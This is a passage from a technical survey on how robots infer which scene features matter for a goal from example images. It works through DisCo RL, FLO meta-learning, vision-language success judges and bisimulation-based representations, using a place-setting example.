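$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times 2^K$$

of being relevant. A feature that has changed even once has odds of zero.

| Photographs with the same value | Probability of relevance if $\pi = 0.5$ | Probability of relevance if $\pi = 0.1$ |
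|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 18% |
| 2 | 80% | 31% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% |

With a prior of 0.1 that the lamp matters, a robot that sees one photograph will probably ignore the lamp. The prior could come from experience of earlier tasks, which is also how some systems learn to recognise a new goal from a few examples. After ten photographs with the lamp on, the robot is almost certain that the lamp has to be on, even if it was on only because the user took them all in one evening. Extra photographs from a single session can therefore make a literal learner worse, because it treats them as independent. Counting the evening as one observation of the lamp would keep the probability that it matters at 18%.

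### Goal distributions

The positions of forks and plates are continuous, and a robot needs a reward to act on, not only a list of relevant features. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, obtain one by fitting a probability distribution to the example states. The robot then tries to reach states that have high probability under it. In the simplest version, the distribution is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the reward for a state $s$ is

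$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

This is a weighted squared distance, like the ones that compare a scene with a single goal image, but here the examples set the weights. The less the examples vary in a direction, the higher its weight. The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ measure how features vary together, so the reward can depend on the gap between two objects without requiring either to be in a particular place.

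Suppose the user photographs four correctly laid places, and the robot can measure positions along the table in centimetres.

| Photograph | Plate | Fork | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 35 | 44.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 65 | 74.5 | 9.5 |

The mean is $\mu = (42.5,\ 52.5)$, and fitting the covariance by maximum likelihood gives

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 281.25 & 277.5 \\ 277.5 & 274 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{56.25}\begin{pmatrix} 274 & -277.5 \\ -277.5 & 281.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

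On one new table, the plate is at 30 and the fork at 40, which is the right gap in a place that none of the photographs show. Both objects are 12.5 cm to the left of their means, and the reward is about −0.35. On another new table, the plate is at 20, exactly as in the first photograph, but the fork is at 22, and the reward is about −173. By ordinary distance, this wrong arrangement is closer to the first photograph (8.5 cm) than the right one is (13.8 cm), so a robot with only that photograph and an unweighted distance would rank it higher.

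The Gaussian reward still depends on where the plate stands. If the plate is at 120 and the fork at 130, the arrangement is correct, but the reward is about −13, the same as when the plate is at its average position and the fork is misplaced by 2.3 cm. The reward is higher when the plate is near the middle of the photographed range, so the robot has a reason to drag it there.

One way to avoid this is to take the plate's position as given and ask only where the fork should go. Nasiriany and colleagues use this kind of conditional Gaussian to break long tasks into steps. Given the objects' positions in the final arrangement, it gives a distribution over the intermediate states that complete the current step. In the fork example, the conditional mean is

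$$52.5 + \frac{277.5}{281.25}\,(p - 42.5)$$

for a plate at $p$. With the plate at 120, the robot puts the fork at about 129, so the gap is 9 cm instead of 10. The missing centimetre comes from a coincidence in the examples: the gaps are slightly smaller when the plate is farther right, and the formula extends that trend well beyond the last photograph. More photographs would weaken the coincidence, and photographs covering the whole table would make the extrapolation unnecessary.

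Nasiriany and colleagues also set small entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ to zero, with a cutoff of 0.25. A feature that varies independently of the others therefore gets no weight once its standard deviation exceeds 2 units. If the cup's position varied by 20 cm, the robot would ignore the cup completely. But the cutoff depends on the units. In millimetres, every entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the fork example would be about 0.05, so the cutoff would remove the weight on the gap as well.

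A single Gaussian can't describe a task with several separate solutions, such as putting the fork on either side of the plate, because its mean would lie in the middle of the plate. A second version of DisCo RL therefore uses a mixture of four Gaussians. For images, a third version fits a Gaussian to an autoencoder's embeddings.

The Gaussian for images has a diagonal covariance, so it weights each dimension of the embedding separately. Without the off-diagonal entries, the correct arrangement in the fork example, with the plate at 30 and the fork at 40, scores −0.56, while a plate at 45 with a fork at 48 scores −0.05 because both objects are near their average positions. The image version can represent the gap between the objects only if some dimension of the embedding happens to encode it.

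In the tests, Nasiriany and colleagues gave the robot 30 to 50 examples of success per task and compared DisCo RL with two alternatives. One was an *oracle*, a learner that receives the true reward. The other was VICE, from *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), which trains a classifier to distinguish the examples from states the robot has visited, and rewards the robot for states the classifier labels successful.

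All three tasks were simulated. In the task for the single Gaussian, an arm had to put a red object in a box and ignore three other objects. In the task for the mixture, a cursor had to carry an object to any of four places. In the image task, the arm had to move its hand to a fixed place despite visual distractions. DisCo RL did better than VICE throughout and often matched the oracle. VICE often failed to learn, possibly because it needs more data. The original VICE experiments used 500 examples of success in one case and 10,000 in another.

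This is good evidence for goal distributions when the robot already knows where the objects are, as it did in the first two tasks. The image task is much weaker evidence for a case like the fork, because its goal was a fixed hand position, not a relation between two objects.

### Averaging many successes

*CORE* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder itself on many successes. Training pulls together the embeddings of successful endings of the same task and pushes them away from those of earlier moments, failed attempts and the endings of other tasks. The method then groups the successful endings into clusters and averages the centres of the largest ones. A robot policy receives this average as its goal, along with the embedding of the current scene. The policies work from 3D point clouds rather than photographs.

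On the nine hardest simulated tasks in the main comparison, the policy succeeded 64.2% of the time without the method and 70.5% with one randomly chosen successful ending as the goal. The success rate was 71.4% with the average of all the endings and 71.7% with the average of the largest clusters. The last three figures differ by less than repeated training runs usually do, so averaging added little over using one example.

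Variety may still have helped during training. The encoder had already trained on 50 demonstrations of each task, and it probably learned from them which differences to ignore. When Sheng and colleagues replaced it with a general-purpose encoder, average success on four tasks fell from 85.7% to 67.4%. The average of the examples doesn't show which features are free, because it doesn't include how much the examples varied. In the fork example, it would put the plate at 42.5 cm and give the policy no information about whether the plate has to be there. The encoder therefore has to remove the plate's position before averaging.

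The number of demonstrations needed differed between tasks. When the task was to move an object past a wall, success levelled off after about 20 demonstrations, while success at placing an object on a shelf rose more gradually up to 100. On a real robot arm, the method raised average success across five tasks from 69% to 85%, and replacing the goal with an embedding of a written instruction gave 67%. The policies had also trained on 100 robot demonstrations of each task, so they had another source of information about the task.

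### When a nuisance feature accompanies every success

More examples don't help if they all share the same irrelevant feature. Suppose every photograph shows the blue tablecloth, and the robot practises on a bare table. A classifier trained to separate the photographs from images of the robot's attempts can do so perfectly by detecting the cloth. It doesn't need to locate the fork, so the robot gets no useful reward for moving the fork.

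*CIVIL* (2025) describes a similar failure in imitation learning. A robot has to grasp a cup, and in every training scene a bowl stands in the same position relative to the cup. The robot can learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl.

An object's location can be just as misleading. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), several models had to use corrections to a robot's motion to learn a feature that depended on a laptop. They all associated the feature with the area where the laptop and a cup had started out, rather than with the laptop itself. As long as the laptop stays put, "near the laptop" and "near this part of the table" describe the same states, so the corrections could not show which one mattered.

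Large robot policies built on pretrained models of images and language may also rely on features that happen to correlate with success in the training data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) names camera viewpoint, background and lighting as such features.

If the correlation is imperfect, removing some of the examples can weaken it. *CUPID* (2025) tested this with a robot that had to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrations showed two strategies equally often, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour. On a white background, the robot often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, which made the other book fall. It succeeded in 44% of trials. CUPID used the results of the robot's attempts to find the demonstrations that were causing the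 failures, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%. This would not help a user whose photographs all show the blue cloth, because every subset of them would show it too. That user would need to photograph at least one place setting without the cloth.

A feature that stays constant across demonstrations sometimes reflects a preference. Genua and colleagues point out that if every demonstration placed a can with its label facing the user, their method would treat the label's direction as a requirement. They see this as a way to adapt the method to a particular user. But the demonstrations would look the same if the user had no preference and happened to pick up the can the same way each time.

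The opposite mistake is also possible, because a feature the user cares about can still vary across the examples. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person wants the robot to stay away from a laptop, but controlling everything at once is difficult, so they concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances.

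In their model, the demonstrations depend on each feature $i$ only through the product $\beta_i \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about the feature and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they attend to it while demonstrating. If either is zero, the feature doesn't affect the demonstrations, so the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about it or just wasn't attending to it. Someone who wants the fork straight but lays it hastily would produce photographs with forks at many angles, and the robot would infer that the angle doesn't matter. More photographs taken just as hastily would only make it more confident, so Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is unsure about and ask for new demonstrations that attend to it.

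## Learning from earlier tasks which features usually matter

A person who has laid many tables knows, before seeing any photograph, that the lamp is unlikely to matter. A robot can get a similar prior from earlier tasks. If the lamp affected success in only 2 of 100 recorded tasks, the prior probability that it matters in the next task is about 2%. By the odds formula for features that keep the same value, this probability rises to 4% after one photograph with the lamp on and 40% after five. If the gap between two objects affected success in 90 of the 100 tasks, a single photograph raises the probability that the gap matters from 90% to 95%.

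A neural network can learn such a prior without anyone listing the features. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method for this, Few-Shot Learning of Objectives (FLO). FLO is a form of meta-learning, in which a network trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from very little data. One of the paper's examples is a fork that belongs to the right of a plate.

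### Five successes and a gradient step

FLO needs a collection of training tasks, each with images labelled as successes or failures. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a training task and draw five of its success images, $o_1, \dots, o_5$.
2. Adapt the network's weights $\theta$ to those five images with a step of gradient descent,
$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathcal{L}\big(1, f(o_k; \theta)\big),$$
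where $f(o;\theta)$ is the network's probability that image $o$ shows a success, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the correct label gets a low probability.
3. Compute the loss of the adapted network on other images from the same task, including failures.
4. Adjust the original weights $\theta$ so that step 2 would have led to a lower loss in step 3.

For a new task, the user supplies five success images and no failures, and the robot carries out only step 2. A gradient step on successes alone tends to push a network towards classifying everything as a success, which is why step 3 has to include failures. The held-out failures penalise this tendency, so training finds starting weights from which the same step raises the predicted probability of success for correct arrangements but not for wrong ones.

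The robot's reward is the adapted network's output if it exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Xie and colleagues added the threshold because the network's probabilities were not always well calibrated, and they chose its value on a separate set of tasks.

### How the training images set the prior

For their object-arrangement experiments, Xie and colleagues photographed pairs of objects in many relative positions. Each task was one relative position, such as the first object to the left of the second. They built 122 tasks from 5,490 images, using some images in several tasks. Each task had about 25 successful and 45 failed examples.

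They placed the robot's arm at random in every image, and put distractors in about a third of them. The arm's position therefore did not help predict the labels in step 3, and a network that responded to it would have had a higher loss. This was true of every task, so the network could learn to ignore the arm before it was given any examples of a new task. If five photographs of the new task all happen to show the arm on the left, that should then do little harm. DisCo RL would treat the arm's position as a requirement, because it learns only from the variation among the examples.

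In the rope experiments, a simulator generated the tasks automatically. A gripper made random movements, and whenever a bead on the rope had moved more than 10 cm, the program saved the rope's shape as a new task. It then created examples of success by moving the rope around the table, giving it one of five colours and slightly disturbing its shape. From 360 tasks, the network could learn that shape matters but colour and position don't, and that small deviations in shape are acceptable.

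As Maeda and colleagues did with their training pairs, the researchers chose the relevant features through the way they generated the data.

### What the prior achieved

The tests gave each method five success images per task. They compared FLO with pixel distance and with distance in an autoencoder's embedding, both measured to the closest of the five images.

| Test | FLO | Autoencoder distance | Pixel distance | Oracle |
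|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: success rate (higher is better) | 77.8% | 44.0% | 33.0% | not tested |
| Rope: median error (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The navigation test had 45 trials in a simulated 3-D world, where an agent had to reach a particular object and a person judged the result. The rope test had 30 tasks, and its error was the average distance between corresponding beads once the two ropes had the same centre. The oracle received this measure as its reward.

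Xie and colleagues ran 20 arrangement tasks on a real robot arm, using objects that were not in the training images. FLO succeeded much more often than either pixel distance or autoencoder distance. In the example plans they show, minimising the autoencoder distance moved the arm to its position in a success image and ignored the objects. Minimising pixel distance did mostly the same.

This is good evidence that a network can learn a prior about which features matter and apply it to new objects. It is weaker evidence that the prior matches what people want, because the test tasks followed the same pattern as the training tasks. For example, the rope error does not depend on colour or position, and neither did the training labels.

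Unfamiliar distractors were the most common cause of failure on the real robot, even though the training images had included other distractors. In the rope tests, most of the poor results came from policies that had maximised their reward by finding rope shapes that the classifier wrongly accepted. A threshold doesn't help against errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. Xie and colleagues suggest collecting these errors as new failures and retraining, much as *Variational Inverse Control with Events* does.

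### When a new task breaks the pattern

Suppose a user wants a red rope on the table and doesn't care about its shape. The five photographs show red ropes in five different shapes. In FLO's training tasks, shape always mattered and colour never did, so the classifier will probably look for something the five shapes have in common, and it may well accept a blue rope.

A careful statistician would do better with the same evidence. Colour mattered in none of the 360 training tasks, so a cautious prior probability that it matters in a new task might be 1 in 362 (adding one imaginary task in which it mattered and one in which it didn't). With five possible colours, the size principle multiplies the odds that colour matters by five for each photograph of a red rope. After five photographs, the odds are $5^5/361 \approx 8.7$ to 1, a probability of about 90%.

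FLO's training works against this inference. About one in 625 sets of five success images would have shared a colour by chance, and the held-out successes would still have come in other colours. The network therefore learned to ignore colour even when all five examples had the same colour. It may not encode colour at all by the end of training, in which case more photographs of red ropes wouldn't help.

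The method also gives no warning when the examples are ambiguous. FLO takes its adaptation step from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) tested MAML on ambiguous sets of face photographs. Each training task depended on two attributes, such as wearing a hat. In the test tasks, the positive examples shared three attributes, so any of three pairs could explain them, but ordinary MAML always settled on one pair.

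Their alternative adds noise to the adaptation step, so the same examples can produce different classifiers. It covered an average of 1.94 of the three explanations, with an accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary MAML. A robot could compare these classifiers and ask the user for help when they disagree. *MURAL* (2021) also trains success classifiers with uncertainty estimates, and uses those estimates to encourage exploration.

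Neither obviously solves the red rope problem. All three explanations in the face test followed the pattern of the training tasks. If colour never mattered in training, the sampled classifiers would probably all ignore it, and their agreement would look like certainty.

### Pretrained models as judges

Many researchers now use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. Pretraining on internet-scale data replaces FLO's small collection of tasks, and should give these models a much broader sense of what people care about. Some developers add training on robot data. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a judge fine-tuned on 52,598 records of robot attempts. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 held-out episodes, all from one model of robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on successes and on failures,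 so guessing scores 50%.

Such training may not carry over to other settings. In *FailBench* (2026), a comparison of success detectors, every detector fine-tuned for robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. No model exceeded 60% balanced accuracy on assembly tasks in which parts had to make contact. A model with that weakness might also be poor at distinguishing 9 cm from 10 cm.

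These two evaluations specify the task with a written instruction. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add example images in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*. They show GPT-5.5 the scene before the task, a success, and a third image to judge. In a test with 20 images of a simulated faucet, the model was right every time, compared with 42% of the time without the two reference images. But in all 20 images, the robot's arm was in nearly the same pose as in the success image. When the arm was elsewhere, with nothing blocking the view, the model accepted 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, which is no better than guessing.

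These figures are rough because they come from ten images of each kind, but the model seems to have treated the arm's pose as part of the goal. FLO had learned to ignore that feature eight years earlier. Most of the prompts Liu and colleagues list tell the model to ignore the arm, and all of them tell it to ignore absolute position. The faucet prompts don't mention the arm, so adding a sentence telling the model to ignore it might have fixed the problem.

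They mainly address this by picking the frame from each attempt that looks most like the success image and having the model judge that frame. This makes the arm's pose match the one in the success image, rather than telling the model that the pose is irrelevant. With this and an added reward for exploration, robots learned 12 simulated tasks more successfully than with five other rewards based on vision-language models.

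### What the models assume when examples are ambiguous

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What Makes a Gavagai?* They generated pictures of animals with unusual combinations of shape, texture and pattern, such as a cat with snake scales and cow patches. A model receives one picture that fits an unknown concept and a few that don't, and has to classify new pictures. Only one of the three attributes defines the concept.

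| Information given to the model | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| Also told the three attributes, and that exactly one counts | 88.6% | 90.4% |

The figures are balanced accuracy. Two current models did much better when told which features to consider. Part of the gap may reflect ambiguity rather than poor reasoning. Without the hint, the concept might require both the cat's shape and the snake scales, and the rejected pictures don't rule this out. The new pictures that fit the concept share only one attribute with the original, so a model that requires both would reject them all. This is the same over-specific reading that makes a robot copy a goal image literally.

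Ogata and colleagues tested the two parts of the hint separately on some open-weight models. Naming the attributes raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 63.1% to 65.6%, while saying that only one property counted lowered it to 59.3%. At least part of the model's difficulty was therefore finding the right features to consider. The researchers did not run this comparison on GPT or Gemini.

Scores also varied by attribute. With the full hint, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 93.8% when shape defined the concept, 90.7% for texture and 81.2% for pattern. Plain comparison of DINOv2 embeddings scored 74.6% for shape but only 53.0% for texture and 54.7% for pattern, so a planner that uses those embeddings may favour shape by default. All three attributes belong to a single animal, so the test provides little evidence about relations such as the gap between a fork and a plate.

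Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, make a model's assumptions visible by having it write them down. Their method starts with a task instruction and a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation, with every moment labelled as success or not. One vision-language model judges the recordings, and another rewrites the instruction to correct the first model's errors. The method keeps a rewrite if it improves a score that gives far more weight to rejecting failures than to recognising successes. In a task with a can, false successes fell from 26.1% to zero on the demonstrations, but the share of true successes recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%.

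They weight false successes so heavily because robots exploit them, as the rope policies did with FLO. In a simulated assembly task, a robot trained on the uncorrected model's outputs collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

Some of the rewritten instructions include coincidental details. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout. One version for closing a box requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table, and another never mentions the lid. Robots trained with different versions still reached similar success rates, presumably because the scene looked the same in practice as in the demonstrations. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the method could overfit if visual conditions change.

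They also tried showing the judge a successful demonstration, and the robots trained on its judgements did worse. In contrast, *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) found that examples improved estimates of task progress, even when they came from unrelated tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that longer inputs make the judgement harder for their model, which has only eight billion parameters. A written criterion is shorter, and a user can read it and delete the mention of the green dot.

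## Representations that ignore what does not affect the robot's control

People tell a robot which features matter, directly or indirectly, when they choose example photographs, training tasks or a written criterion. Recordings of the robot's own actions also contain evidence about which features matter. After enough practice at a table, a robot could learn that its actions don't change the wallpaper and that the wallpaper doesn't affect how forks slide. It could then leave the wallpaper out of its representation without being told to.

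### The bisimulation metric

Two states are *bisimilar* if they give the same reward now and lead to equivalent states afterwards, so an agent that only wants reward has no reason to tell them apart. The *bisimulation metric* measures how far two states are from this. For a robot that follows a fixed policy, it is

$$d(s_i, s_j) = |r(s_i) - r(s_j)| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j)\big),$$

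where $r$ is the reward, $P(\cdot \mid s)$ is the probability distribution over the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, measured with $d$ itself. If each state has only one possible successor, $W_1$ is just the distance between the two successors.

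Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step in which the fork is 10 cm to the right of the plate, its policy moves the fork towards that place, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A table with the fork in place and a table with the fork one action away differ in reward by 1. A step later, both have the fork in place, so the distance between the original two tables is 1. If the fork on the second table is instead two actions away, the distance is $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$.

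Two correctly laid tables, one with the blue cloth and one bare, have equal rewards. A step later they still differ only in the cloth, so their distance $x$ has to satisfy $x = 0.9x$, which makes it zero. Differences in the lamp, the plate's own position or the cup also give zero distance, as long as the cup stays out of the fork's way. If the cup blocks the fork and the robot needs an extra action, the distance is positive, as it should be.

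A metric that follows a single policy can fail to distinguish states that require different actions. A fork two actions too far left and a fork two actions too far right earn the same rewards, so the metric assigns them a distance of zero, although the robot has to move them in opposite directions. An older form of the metric separates them by taking the largest difference over all possible actions, but it is impractical to compute for a robot with continuous movements.

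*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) turned the metric into a training method called Deep Bisimulation for Control. The method trains an encoder until the distance between two embeddings matches the right-hand side of the equation, with a learned model predicting the next embeddings. When natural videos played behind simulated robots, it learned substantially better than methods that reconstruct the image. On a simulated highway, it drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 metres for a standard algorithm working directly from the images. These tests are somewhat narrow. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) points out that most studies of such metrics trained only on greyscale background videos and judged robustness only by the reward the agent collected.

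An encoder that Zhang and colleagues trained on walking also worked for standing and running. They expect it would not work for picking up objects, because objects do not affect a reward for walking, so the encoder would have discarded information about them.

So the metric separates the features that matter from those that don't if someone supplies the right reward. But to write the reward for the fork, that person must know that only the gap matters, which the photograph doesn't show.

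### Getting the reward from the goal image

A photograph alone can define a reward if the robot gets 1 for reaching the photographed state and 0 otherwise. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use this reward to extend the bisimulation metric to pairs of a state and a goal. Taken literally, this reward makes the cup's position relevant again, because a table with the fork in place but the cup in the middle still earns 0.

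Their method also allows a less literal kind of request. It trains two encoders, $\phi$ for pairs and $\psi$ for single states, so that

$$\psi(g) - \psi(s) \approx \phi(s, g).$$

(This $\phi$ is a learned embedding, not the user's feature map.) The pair embedding represents the change from start to goal, and adding it to a new state gives a goal for that state. The user can therefore supply photographs from before and after the task was done in another scene, and ask the robot to do the same in the current scene.

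Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested this in simulated workspaces with drawers, a button and irrelevant objects. Given a before-and-after pair of images from a different scene, the robot succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the best alternative method. With videos playing in the background, the figures were 30% and 15%. When the robot was given an ordinary goal image of its own scene, an autoencoder did better than their method without the videos (52% against 44%) but much worse with them (12% against 32%).

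In the fork example, a "before" photograph would show that the plate and the cup had not moved, which suggests that the robot can leave them alone. It would still be unclear whether the fork's position depends on the plate or on the table.

The metric can also treat different tasks as the same. If every reward is 0 until the robot reaches the goal, and each action always has the same outcome in a given state, the metric distinguishes tasks only by how many steps they take. Pressing a button in ten steps and closing a drawer in ten steps would then have distance zero. The experiments did better than that, presumably because other parts of the training kept such tasks apart, but Hansen-Estruch and colleagues list the dependence on step counts as a limitation. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) replaces the difference in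 rewards with the difference in actions, so two tasks are close if they require similar movements. This helps skills transfer to unfamiliar mazes, but a robot couldn't use it to decide whether to make a given movement with the fork or the cup.

*Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) uses the goal image in a simpler way, by subtracting the current image from it. An ordinary world model uses much of its capacity to predict things irrelevant to the task. This model takes both images and predicts how the difference between them will change under the robot's actions. Anything that looks the same in both images subtracts to zero, so the model needn't represent it.

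The model was trained on 2,000 episodes of random movement at a simulated table, with the last frame of each sampled sequence serving as the goal. Its predictions were worse than those of the comparison models when averaged over 1,000 random action sequences. But they were much better on the ten sequences that came closest to the goal, the only kind a planner needs to recognise. The method raised success by 10 to 20 percentage points on three of four tasks with blocks and a door.

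The subtraction works when the goal image and the scene share the features that don't matter to the task, as two frames of one recording nearly always do. On the second evening at the dining table, the difference image would show the missing cloth and the dark lamp as well as the fork. Nair and colleagues expect changing light and moving distractors to cause problems, and write that a person would likely have to indicate which kinds of variation are relevant.

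### What dual goal representations guarantee

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by how long it takes to get there from everywhere else. If the world has $K$ states, the goal $g$ becomes the list

$$\big[\,n(s_1, g),\; n(s_2, g),\; \dots,\; n(s_K, g)\,\big],$$

where $n(s, g)$ is the number of steps on the shortest route from $s$ to $g$. (With uncertain outcomes, a discounted equivalent takes its place.) Since real robots have far too many states for a list, Park and colleagues train one embedding for states and one for goals, so that their inner product approximates a function of the step count. The policy then receives the goal's embedding in place of the goal image.

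They prove that, in the ideal version, the list contains enough information for an optimal policy and is identical for any two goal images of the same underlying state. In image-based robotics, they take the underlying state to be the poses of the arm and the objects. Photographs of the same table in bright and dim light would therefore have the same representation. Moving the cup between photographs would change the representation, because an arrangement that already matches one photograph might be forty steps from matching the other.

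The invariance comes from the theorem's definition of success as matching the underlying state. Under that definition, lighting doesn't matter but the pose of every object on the table does, whether or not the user cares about it.

The representation raised average success on 13 simulated tasks from 34% to 41% when the robot could read positions directly. It also worked better when random noise was added to the goals, though random noise is a much simpler disturbance than a missing tablecloth. On seven image-based tasks, it was best or tied for best on five. It never succeeded on the other two, both puzzles, while a policy given the raw goal image succeeded 22% and 65% of the time. That policy could compare the goal image with the scene pixel by pixel, and it also failed when Park and colleagues made it process the two images separately.

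### JEPA-Bisim: leaving out the reward

A planner that has to serve goals nobody has thought of yet can't train on their rewards. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, therefore drop the reward term from the bisimulation metric and keep only the comparison of next states. Their system starts from DINO-WM, the planner that minimises distance between DINOv2 embeddings, and puts a small extra encoder between the visual features and the planner:

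1. DINOv2, which stays frozen, turns an image into 196 patches with 384 numbers each.
2. The extra encoder compresses each patch to 32 numbers. Call the result $w$.
3. A transition model $T$ predicts the next $w$ from recent embeddings and actions.
4. The planner works as in DINO-WM, but on $w$ instead of the DINOv2 embeddings.

The extra encoder and the transition model train together on two losses. The dynamics loss makes the predictions accurate:

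$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \lVert w_{t+1} - T(w_t, a_t) \rVert^2.$$

The bisimulation loss takes two moments from the recordings, with embeddings $w_t$ and $w'_t$, and asks that their distance match the discounted distance between their predicted successors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bisim}} = \big(\lVert w_t - w'_t \rVert - \gamma \lVert T(w_t, a_t) - T(w'_t, a'_t) \rVert\big)^2.$$

Toso and colleagues tested the system in PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a maze, and in the block-pushing task Push-T. They trained the Push-T models on only 1,000 samples to see how well the methods work with little data. They report drops in success relative to each model's success on the usual background, which the table converts to success rates. "Randomised" is DINO-WM with altered backgrounds in 40% of its training data.

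| Change to the scene | Maze: DINO-WM (%) | Maze: randomised (%) | Maze: JEPA-Bisim (%) | Push-T: DINO-WM (%) | Push-T: JEPA-Bisim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 82 | 78 | 48 | 36 |
| Slight change | 72 | 82 | 80 | 38 | 36 |
| Colour gradient | 60 | 82 | 76 | 38 | 36 |
| Large colour change | 56 | 68 | 86 | 14 | 32 |
| Large colour gradient | 48 | 64 | 78 | 24 | 32 |
| Moving distractors | 78 | 82 | 82 | 12 | 30 |

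Each figure comes from 50 trials, so gaps of less than about ten points mean little, but the large ones are convincing. In the maze, the strongest colour gradient cut DINO-WM's success from 80% to 48% and did not change JEPA-Bisim's. Moving distractors hardly affected DINO-WM in the maze but cut its success on Push-T from 48% to 12%. JEPA-Bisim was steadier on Push-T but started lower, so DINO-WM still did at least as well under the two mildest changes.

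It is less clear that bisimulation explains these results. Without the reward term, the metric has to satisfy $d = \gamma W_1$, and the only bounded metric that does so assigns zero distance between all states. If the largest distance between any two states were $D$, the right-hand side could be at most $\gamma D$, so $D \le \gamma D$, which forces $D$ to be zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) had proved more generally, in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, that under a fixed policy the largest distance is at most a constant times the largest difference in reward, whatever the dynamics. The exact metric without rewards therefore ignores the fork as well as the tablecloth.

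Toso and colleagues argue that the transition term is enough to define a meaningful equivalence, because a reward predictor's loss fell almost to zero early in training and so added little to learning. But a reward that rarely changes is easy to predict, and it can still be the only thing that keeps the metric $d$ from being zero everywhere. They also prove that the planning costs of two states differ by at most a multiple of $d$, assuming that the encoder's error is no larger than $d$. If $d$ is zero everywhere, the assumption holds only if the encoder gives every image the same embedding.

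The encoder can collapse to a constant embedding, which makes both losses zero because it is also perfectly predictable. To prevent this, the method adds a regulariser that keeps a minimum spread among the embeddings in each batch along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The regulariser exempts the first component, which in DINOv2's features mostly reflects background and layout, so that the encoder can discard the background without a penalty.

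This exemption probably explains much of the embeddings' reduced sensitivity to background. Toso and colleagues plotted three maze states, each under three backgrounds. After 50 rounds of training with a standard regulariser, which pushes the embeddings to spread out in every dimension, they still separated by background. After 40 more rounds with the first component exempt, images of the same state lay closer together. The extra training may account for some of the change. But the altered backgrounds appeared only at test time, so the bisimulation loss was never computed across two backgrounds. None of the ablations removes that loss, so its contribution is unknown.

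For this exemption, the researchers judged which direction holds nuisance features, and they say it may not suit every encoder or environment. On a dining table, "layout" could easily include the plate's position.

### A cup the robot can move

Other methods sort features by whether the robot can affect them. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits a world model's embedding into a controllable part of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part of 64. One network is trained to predict the robot's action from two consecutive controllable parts. Another is trained to predict it from the uncontrollable parts, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. The planner measures distance to the goal image using only the controllable part.

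With two coloured rectangles added to the image, this model, which splits its embedding, moved a simulated two-jointed arm to its goal in 48% of trials. The success rate was 7% for LeWM, the model it builds on, and 10% for a version that recovers actions from an undivided embedding. On three other tasks, the undivided version did about as well as the split one (86% and 87% on Push-T), so recovering actions accounts for most of the gain there. With more distractors, the split mattered again, as success on Push-T fell to 27% for the undivided version and 57% for the split one. In scenes without distractors, the split model did worse than LeWM, with 78% success on Push-T compared with 96%.

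Byrd and colleagues assume that no action of the robot can change a distractor. This is true of wallpaper but not of the cup on the dining table, which the robot can move just as it can move the fork. The cup's position therefore belongs in the controllable part of the representation. The distance to the photograph then depends on where the cup is, and the planner can reduce that distance by moving the cup.

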